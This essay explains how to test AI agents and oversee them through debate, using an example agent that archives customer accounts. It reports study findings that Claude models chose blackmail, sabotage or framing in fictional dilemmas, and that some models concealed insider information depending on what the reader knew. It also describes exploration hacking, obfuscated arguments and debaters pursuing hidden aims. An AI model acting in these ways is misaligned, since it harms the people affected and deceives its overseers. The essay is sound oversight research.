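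The machine would pass an hour-long test, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns the man's method will stop crediting him with the brilliant play.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He argued that some methods, such as looking up every reply, rule intelligence out. He did not require the system to work like a human brain, since Martians might think by quite different means and still be intelligent.

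An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation on each atom could hold every five-sentence conversation (10⁷⁵) but not every six-sentence one (10⁹⁰).

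Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute. They could add to their definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion of possibilities. But Block pointed out that this would concede his argument, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system.

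The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) accepts that extra conditions are necessary but argues that the test itself can reveal whether a machine meets them. The test provides statistical rather than logical proof, under weak assumptions about which machines could exist. Shieber developed this idea in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which one party questions another until a false claim would have only a tiny chance of surviving. A machine of any realistic size could store replies to only a tiny fraction of possible long conversations, so unpredictable questions would almost certainly lead to one for which it had no stored reply. In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014), Shieber worked out how long a test such a machine could pass, given the size of its store and how densely the store can hold information.

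*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) offers a different reply, which is that the table must not be created by thinking beings acting out the answers. Block's programmers come close to this when they imagine what Aunt Bertha would say. On this view, his example shows only that a machine can replay the results of someone else's thinking.

Block and Shieber partly answer different questions. If the question is what the word "intelligence" means, a machine matters even if it is only conceivable. Shieber's argument is more relevant to an examiner, who wants to know what is likely to be producing the answers she gets. She can rule out a complete table because it would not fit into any computer.

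The user cannot rule out that the agent relies partly on stored answers. Block suggested that a machine with some stored conversations and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people. Language models have seen many standard exam questions and their answers in training. The user should therefore invent accounts with unusual combinations of logins, payments and refunds. This makes a stored answer unlikely, but the agent could still be applying a wrong rule.

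### When a test made for people works for a model

Teachers can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that the same few questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand in the ways people do.

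They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions that only the correct human interpretation answers correctly throughout:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

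F_l is the corresponding set for language models. A keystone works for models too if every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h. The two sets don't have to be equal, because mistakes that only people make don't affect whether the keystone works for models. If a model answers the whole keystone correctly but its interpretation is still wrong, it has what is called potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

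For example, suppose people only ever misread the archiving policy by looking at logins alone or at payments alone. Accounts B and C are then a keystone, because each exposes one of the two mistakes. Suppose also that both accounts have a "premium" tag, and that account K is like account B but has no tag.

| Rule | Account B | Account C | Account K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's policy | keep | keep | keep |
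| No login for twelve months | archive | keep | archive |
| No payment for twelve months | keep | archive | keep |
| No "premium" tag | keep | keep | archive |

A person who answered B and C correctly would have understood the policy, but an agent that looks only at the tag would also answer both correctly and then archive account K.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers used a definition as the keystone. The seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. For judging whether an example fitted the concept, the reported rate was 0.55. This rate is doubled so that 1 is equivalent to guessing, which means the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

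A definition may be too easy a keystone, since teachers don't rely on definitions alone. The researchers therefore simulated longer keystones that also required correct answers about several examples. These were only modestly better at predicting whether a model would get ten further examples right.

They also tested whether the models disagreed with themselves. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek R1 0.04. But DeepSeek R1 was one of the seven models that often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly, so checking whether an agent agrees with itself would miss such failures.

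The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how people do on the same tasks. Students can also recite a definition they cannot use. The study shows that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use the concept. It gives less reason to think that people would do much better.

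Whatever the failure rate is, a short test is only as good as the examiner's list of possible misunderstandings, and a list based on human students may leave out those a model has. The user can add to her list by asking the agent for its reasons and by changing details that should not matter, such as the tag or the customer's name.

### Right once and right every time

Until now, the interpretation f has been fixed, but a language model may answer the same question differently on different tries. Humanity's First Exam measures this with 136 families of four questions, each containing an original and three variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues compared how many families a model could solve given several tries with how many it solved reliably across tries and variants.

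For twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the first figure was between 98.5% and 100%, and the second ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest reliable score. The models could therefore do nearly all the tasks, and they differed mostly in how often they succeeded.

These figures don't show how often a model fails in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. An archiving agent would probably make fewer mistakes on typical accounts and more on accounts with unusual histories.

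A single run can also hide a difference between two models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were too close to separate the models clearly. But Astra solved all 25 problems in one group in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

The user can calculate how much a run of correct answers tells her. If the agent's error rate is e, it gets n randomly chosen accounts right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, assuming that its errors are independent. She can be 95% confident that e is below the value at which this probability is 5%:

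e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 correct answers, e is 9.5%, so the agent could still make nearly a hundred mistakes in a thousand accounts. For 300, e is 1.0%. The formula applies only to accounts that she picks at random. Accounts such as B and C, which she picks to expose a particular mistake, can reveal a wrong rule much sooner but don't give an error rate.

### Why a later answer need not report an earlier state

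After the agent has archived an account, the user may ask what it was thinking at the time. It will usually give a reason, but it may have come up with that reason only after she asked.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to illustrate the problem. Someone tells a language model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". A few questions later, the person asks which number it chose, and it answers "7". The model seems to be reporting a choice it made at the start.

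A standard language model's internal state depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far. The model uses that state to score each possible next token, and a selection rule picks one, often partly at random. If every round of a number-guessing game has the same text up to the final question, the model is in the same state each time. If it then answers "7" in one round and "3" in another, the difference arose when it selected the answer, so it cannot have chosen 7 in the first round and 3 in the second beforehand.

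Shkolnikov tested this with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and a list of ten options. When the models were only instructed to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%, so they can keep a secret choice if the text contains it. Once a randomly selected choice was in the text, the models gave explanations that fitted it, although no reason for it had existed before.

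The argument has limits. A model may favour 7 in every game, and this preference can exist before anyone asks. Some models also write private notes before they reply. If such a model writes "7" in its notes and can still read them later, it has chosen a number.

The archiving agent's case also differs from the game because its decision about an account did have causes, so the user can test whether the agent has explained it correctly. Suppose the agent says it kept account B open because of last month's payment. In a new conversation, the user can give it a copy of the record without the payment, and then another copy without the "premium" tag. If only removing the tag changes the decision, the explanation was wrong. If neither change makes a difference, the payment and the tag may each have been enough on its own, so she can then remove both.

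She could also have the agent state its reason before it decides. The agent then makes its decision with that reason already in the text, though it may still ignore it. For finished jobs, a log of which records the agent read and what it did is better evidence than its recollections.

An agent can give a false report without lying. Shkolnikov showed records to two models and asked questions about them. Random selection sometimes produced a false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher score. In the cases where the selection rule allowed this, about one answer in five was false. An examiner who gets a false report should therefore repeat the question before drawing conclusions about the agent's honesty.

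Some false reports do depend on what the listener knows. In another experiment, the models played a trading system that had used a secret tip about a merger, and were asked whether it had received inside information. Their preference for concealing the tip was higher when the manager reading the report did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the wording and almost disappeared for Qwen when the question was phrased negatively. Shkolnikov does not conclude that the models had a deceptive aim of their own, since the aim could have come from the role or from training.

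A user can look for the same effect by asking the agent about its work in two separate conversations and mentioning in only one of them that she has the full log. If the agent admits a mistake only when she mentions the log, she has reason to distrust its other reports. Going by its full title, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* describes a related failure in which models notice that a problem is impossible but still report solving it.

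### Training on the examination

An examination also loses value if developers train the agent to pass it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined this using fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model can reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 used such means after different kinds of extra training.

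| Extra training | Unethical choices in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with acceptable behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice (3 million tokens) | about the same as the larger set |

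The last two kinds of training had almost the same effect on the test score but different effects on behaviour elsewhere. The model trained on advice did best in a broader automated check of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

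Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, reportedly showed a similar pattern. It had been trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

A short calculation shows how much evidence such training can destroy. Suppose the user thinks that there is a 50% chance that the agent understands the policy. An agent that understands it passes her examination 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the probability that it understands is

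0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%.

If training on the questions raises the second agent's pass rate to 90%, the result is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The agent's score looks better than ever, but the user has learned almost nothing from it.

This can happen without any change to the model. If the user puts accounts B and C into the instructions as examples, those accounts no longer test whether the agent can apply the policy to a new case. The same is true if she rewrites the instructions after each failure until the agent passes her ten test accounts. She should hold some accounts back and replace any she has used to make corrections. For the same reason, Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their exam.

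Training on the test does no harm if the test covers everything that matters. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards. If the company had only six kinds of account, the user could teach the agent all six. But she wants to draw conclusions about accounts she hasn't seen.

Learning to recite a text can also change behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The models that recalled its contents better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. But after this training, the models still gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The user may likewise get different answers to "What does the policy say about account B?" and "What will you do with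 account B?", and should ask both.

### From answers to actions

An agent may answer the second question correctly and still act differently, as when the agent in the earlier example agreed about payments but left its program unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for Claude 4's misbehaviour suggests a more general gap between talking and acting. Nearly all the model's training in avoiding harm had consisted of conversations in which it had no tools, such as one for sending email. This training had been enough for models that mainly chatted, but not for one that could act.

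Training on advice conversations shows that good answers can carry over to actions. Claude only discussed other people's dilemmas in these conversations, but after the training it behaved better when it faced dilemmas itself and had tools. Whether good answers carry over therefore depends on how developers trained the model, and an examiner usually doesn't know this in enough detail to predict the result.

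Even a different name can change how an agent behaves. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". If the company's agent has its own name and role, the user should question it under that name and with its usual tools.

The closest test to the real job is to let the agent archive accounts in a copy of the database and compare the results with the policy. If the agent recognises the copy as a test, it may take more care than usual, or less because no customer can lose access. She can reduce this risk by having the agent archive a small batch of real accounts, if she can restore them, and checking each one before it continues.

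## How debate between AI systems is used for oversight

The user can check a small batch of archived accounts herself, but some work is too long or too difficult for the person who has to check it. In debate, a second AI system looks for the mistakes, and the person only judges the dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot evaluate directly. The basic game works as follows:

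1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gets a reward at the loser's expense, and training on these rewards makes winning behaviour more likely.

After training, users can take a system's answer without running a debate. Irving and colleagues suggest training an agent that takes actions by holding one debate for each action. People don't have time to judge that many debates, so another model could learn to predict human verdicts.

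The judge's opinion decides who wins a debate between AI systems, whereas in Prakken's persuasion dialogues anyone can work out who is ahead from the attacks and surrenders. Debate therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. Researchers have since tested it with human and AI judges, often by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer.

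### Why one step can be enough

In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and doesn't cover the beaches or the weather. A debater that abandons the line and suggests Hawaii should lose. If both debaters always make their strongest available statement, a single line is evidence of how the other possible arguments would have turned out.

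For counting problems, this reasoning is exact. Irving and colleagues count prime numbers, but the same method works for the archiving job. Suppose the user wants to know how many of 16 accounts have paid in the last year. The correct answer is six, but one system, the proposer, claims five. The proposer has to divide its count between the two halves of the list. The other system, the challenger, picks the half whose count it disputes, and they repeat this on that half until one account is left.

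| Accounts in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | How the proposer divides its count | Half that the challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 5 | 6 | 2 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 4 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 11–12 |
| 11–12 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 11, 0 in 12 | 12 |

The user checks that the proposer's numbers add up and then opens the record for account 12. It shows a payment, so the proposer loses. Two correct halves would add up to a correct total, so if the proposer's total is wrong, the challenger can always pick a half that is also wrong. A list of a million accounts would take 20 divisions, and the user would still open only one record.

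Irving and colleagues extend this idea with a theorem from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. With statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the proposer can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the proposer can make an opening statement that leaves it a good response to whatever the challenger replies, and so on until H decides in its favour. A debate with only one statement covers the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited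 number of turns.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the example, the challenger could pick the half with the wrong count each time only because it knew the true counts.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

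Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried out debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win, and changed the rules to prevent them. One of these was ambiguity. Suppose the proposer wants to archive a list of accounts that nobody has logged in to for a year. It makes two claims:

- None of these accounts has made a payment in the last year.
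- An account with no logins and no payments for a year is inactive.

Automatic payments were made on some of the accounts. If the challenger disputes the first claim, the proposer can reply that "payment" means one the customer makes by hand, and if the challenger disputes the second, that it means any payment.

Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater at that point. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which claim is now in dispute. If the copy answers that automatic payments count, the opponent attacks the first claim; otherwise, it attacks the second. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. With unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose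 solutions are exponentially long.

Cross-examination cannot bring out something that neither debater knows, and so it did not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. These contain an error that no participant can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that someone made by multiplying two secret primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none by choosing a number X and making two claims:

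- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. If it could always tell, it could narrow down the range until it found a factor, and much of today's encryption relies on factoring being infeasible. A copy of the dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, so questioning it doesn't help.

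Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could learn to recognise it. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that were harder to recognise. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would use, and that is about as likely to be true as false if the debater's answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this. Eventually it is either defending something true or has made several false assumptions that imply the wrong answer.

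Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters' largest disagreement over any final step was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely to be right. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Such small differences matter in a long argument. If 30 independent steps must all be right, the conclusion has a 74% chance of being right when each step is 99% certain, but only 29% when each is 96% certain.

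Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debater could verify with that power. This would rule out many of the very long arguments that had made debate attractive.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols for arguments within this limit. The proposer writes out every step, the challenger points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest side can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, because a challenger can find any error by checking each written step.

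Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if people always give the same answer to the same question, the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. They also proved a version for cases where people disagree, in which each judgement has a probability. In their example, the proposer reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If the challenger disputes this prediction, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

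This version requires the argument to be "K-Lipschitz", meaning that if the probability of every human judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most about Kδ. The number of judgements then grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the argument. But even for K = 1, the published protocol calls for 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million, to settle a disputed human judgement. These constants were probably chosen to simplify the proof, but the theorem does not imply that a few raters would be enough.

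A greater difficulty is that the proposer must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long to write even when the AI system's own computation is short. For a large program, for example, the proposer would have to document why every part works. Recursive debate avoids this because the debaters write out only the disputed parts, but the problem of obfuscated arguments then returns.

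### Estimating where the mistake is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursion but no longer require the challenger to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if this probability favours its answer.
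2. The prover predicts whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses it if it predicted the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
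5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses by how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover that predicted "too high" gains the difference, 0.3, multiplied by a factor that increases in later rounds.

These rules leave the prover little to gain from obfuscation. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. The prover cannot tell which of these estimates are too high or too low, so it can expect to gain very little whichever subclaim it picks.

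Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how sensitive it is to errors:

- **Completeness:** If an honest prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument is stable enough, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's expected reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the probability that the prover's answer is correct, and η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power.

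A prover that is right only half the time can therefore expect little more than half of what an honest prover is guaranteed.

The first result depends on an assumption called ρ-stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a ρε chance of changing, even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. For an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, so the same error rate gives a limit of 10%.

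Correct arguments that depend on many exact steps, such as mathematical proofs, may therefore fail even when both systems can identify them as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. The soundness result does not assume stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument.

Stability also reduces the number of runs needed for training. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a naive recursive debate might need about 10⁵ = 100,000 runs before the challenger catches an error. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 runs for a useful training signal. But the proven bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for q = 10. The method therefore seems practical only if the prover can divide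 a claim into very few parts.

The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on a question that people cannot answer. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the results above come from the July 2026 version.

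### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger gives the number of one that it considers wrong. The judge reads this number, the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most

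log₂ s + 3 bits.

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge needs to read about 23 bits, most of which only specify where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems for which the number of bits read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly extended version of PSPACE. They also prove that the judge cannot read far fewer bits. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs to read about 20 bits, and checking at random could save only about three.

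Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That figure is too low in general. If checking the debate takes a circuit of n³ gates for an input of n bits, their formula gives about 63 bits. That is still very little, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Human judges also don't read isolated bits. To decide whether an automatic payment counts as a payment under a policy, the user needs to know what "payment" means in the policy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether judges could read as little in debates between real language models.

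### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm where people plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The paper considers the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

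One copy of the agent answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate beforehand and continues training it while it works. The case rests on four claims:

| Claim | What it still needs |
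|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better with another strategy. | Evidence that the models are not avoiding successful strategies to keep training from reinforcing them |
| At this equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases. | A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, stable arguments for the questions that matter, and human judgements that reliably reward correct answers |
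| The share of mistakes stays below a fixed limit while the agent is in use. | Continued training that keeps up with changes in the agent's work |
| Mistakes at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm. | A secure data centre, and tasks in which no small number of mistakes is disastrous |

The first claim is the furthest from being established. A model might avoid a strong counterargument during training to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and write that nobody currently knows how to rule it out reliably. One of their ideas is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, that is evidence that it was not withholding strong arguments.

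For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. Its main theorem was later corrected, which shows how much this part of the case depends on new mathematics, although they expect the structure of their argument to work with other protocols too. They limit the agent to research questions without value judgements, where they expect people's judgements to be less biased.

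The fourth claim is needed because debate training limits only the average number of mistakes. If the archiving agent locks out one paying customer in a thousand, the company can apologise and restore the account. The argument would not cover an agent that could permanently delete the whole database, since even one mistake would be unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues do not believe anyone can yet make a strong safety case this way, but they hope further research will fill the gaps.

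### Winning with a hidden aim

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have influenced the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with several different sets of true statements and choose the one that serves another aim. For example, a challenger could correctly show that an archiving list contains paying customers by citing only accounts that one employee manages. The user would reach the right verdict about the list but might wrongly conclude that this employee is unusually careless.

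In one model of debate, a debater has a task objective Φ, such as winning, and a latent objective Ψ. It maximises the expected value of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight of the latent objective, while keeping its expected task performance above a set level. In the main example, Ψ measures how many bits of information the debate reveals to the judge about a hidden matter unrelated to the question.

Holland and colleagues apply this to doubly-efficient debate, which has to tolerate small errors in the proposer's probabilities because human judgements vary. The proposer can therefore reveal information by choosing whether to make its probabilities slightly too high or too low, and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of this bias, until nothing is left to reveal. Halving the bias makes it harder to detect, and using four times as many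 rounds makes up for the lost information.

As a partial remedy, the challenger can look for errors that persist over several rounds instead of judging each round separately. This leaves less room for bias but gives the judge more work, and the debate may still reveal other things.

The formal result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A proposer that shifts its probabilities is slightly inaccurate, so the model shows what a proposer can do when small errors are tolerated, not when all its statements are true. The unlucky employee case can arise without any inaccuracy, so a check for persistent errors would miss it. The proposal for prover-estimator debate had already listed a related problem for future work, that debaters might hide information in their subclaims.

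### Two debaters or three

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers AI systems that all know the correct answer but have fixed aims of their own. They answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. If all agree, a person has to accept their answer. Otherwise, each system presents one piece of evidence for its answer in every round, and the person then chooses.

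The person in this model ignores that the systems selected the evidence. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one. A system earns one point if the person selects it, and if several systems gave the winning answer, the person selects one of them at random. Every system also receives ε if the person is right, so when ε is negative, every system loses points for a right answer.

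Sornwanee proves the following results for questions with two possible answers, many rounds of evidence, and small values of λ and ε, assuming that each system correctly predicts how later systems will respond.

| | Even number of systems | Odd number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is slightly easier to support (λ > 0), and the systems slightly prefer the person to be wrong (ε < 0) | all give the true answer | all give the false answer |
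| The truth is slightly harder to support (λ < 0), and the systems slightly prefer the person to be right (ε > 0) | all give the false answer | all give the true answer |

The larger group always wins because it presents more evidence. With two systems, a disagreement is a tie, and the answer that is easier to support wins. With three systems, if the first two disagree, the third can make either answer win. It would share the point with one other system in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether it prefers the person to be right or wrong. The first two foresee this and give the same answer as the third from the start. Adding a third system as a safeguard could therefore turn a unanimous true answer into a unanimous false one.

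With two debaters, the result depends on whether the truth is easier to support than a false answer, which is close to the claim Irving and colleagues started from. Sornwanee assumes an answer to this question and doesn't test it. The model also leaves out refutation, since the systems can only add evidence for their own answers. In the dispute over the 16 accounts, the challenger won by leading the user to the record that proved the proposer wrong. The person in Sornwanee's model would instead have added up the evidence for each answer, five and six.

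## Examination and debate compared

An examination tests how well an agent understands something, whereas a debate tests whether an answer is right. An agent that understands the archiving policy may still give a wrong answer because it misreads a date in one record. An agent with a wrong rule can produce a perfect list if the rule happens to give the same result as the policy for every account in it.

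| | Examination | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | How well the agent understands the policy | Whether a particular answer is right |
| Who looks for flaws | The user | The opposing AI system |
| What the user must know | The right answers to her test questions, or at least whether the agent's answers fit together | Enough to judge the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing |
| What it assumes about honesty | The agent will act as it answers | One debater argues for the right answer and is as able as its opponent |
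| Human time | Grows with the number of questions, but the result also bears on later jobs | Short for each answer, but a new answer needs a new debate unless developers have trained the system through debate |
| Typical failures | The user doesn't think of the misunderstanding, gives away the answer, or mistakes agreement for understanding | Neither debater finds the flaw, or the wrong side persuades the judge |

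In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write that debate assumes, among other things, that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They worry most about the second assumption. An examiner doesn't need to trust the agent on cases where she knows the right answer, but she does need its answers to predict what it will do.

### The archiving job under both methods

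Suppose the agent proposes to archive 1,000 accounts, and 20 of them belong to paying customers. In 12 cases the payments were automatic, and the agent wrongly believes that automatic payments don't count. In the other 8 it understood the policy but misread a date.

In an examination, the user asks about an invented account with automatic payments, and the agent replies that it would archive the account. She corrects the rule, and the agent makes a new list. If it applies the correction, all 12 accounts drop out without her opening any of their records. The 8 accounts with misread dates remain, because her questions were about the policy. If she also checks 30 random accounts on the new list, she has about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the 8.

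In a debate, a second agent argues that the list contains a paying customer and names the account. The user opens the record, sees the payment and rejects the list. This takes a few minutes, but she learns about only one account. She can't tell from the record whether the first agent misread a date or misunderstood the policy. If the first agent removes only this account, 19 mistakes remain.

The second agent may also be a copy of the first with the same wrong rule. It could then find the misread dates by rereading the records, but it would not object to the other 12 accounts. Neither debater would mention automatic payments, and the user would have no reason to ask about them.

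### What a single respondent can prove

In principle, questioning one AI system is enough to check any statement in PSPACE, the class of problems that debate covers. In 1992 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier with limited computing power can do this by questioning a single respondent with unlimited computing power. In this method, called an interactive proof, the verifier chooses some of the questions at random, and the check works even if the respondent lies.

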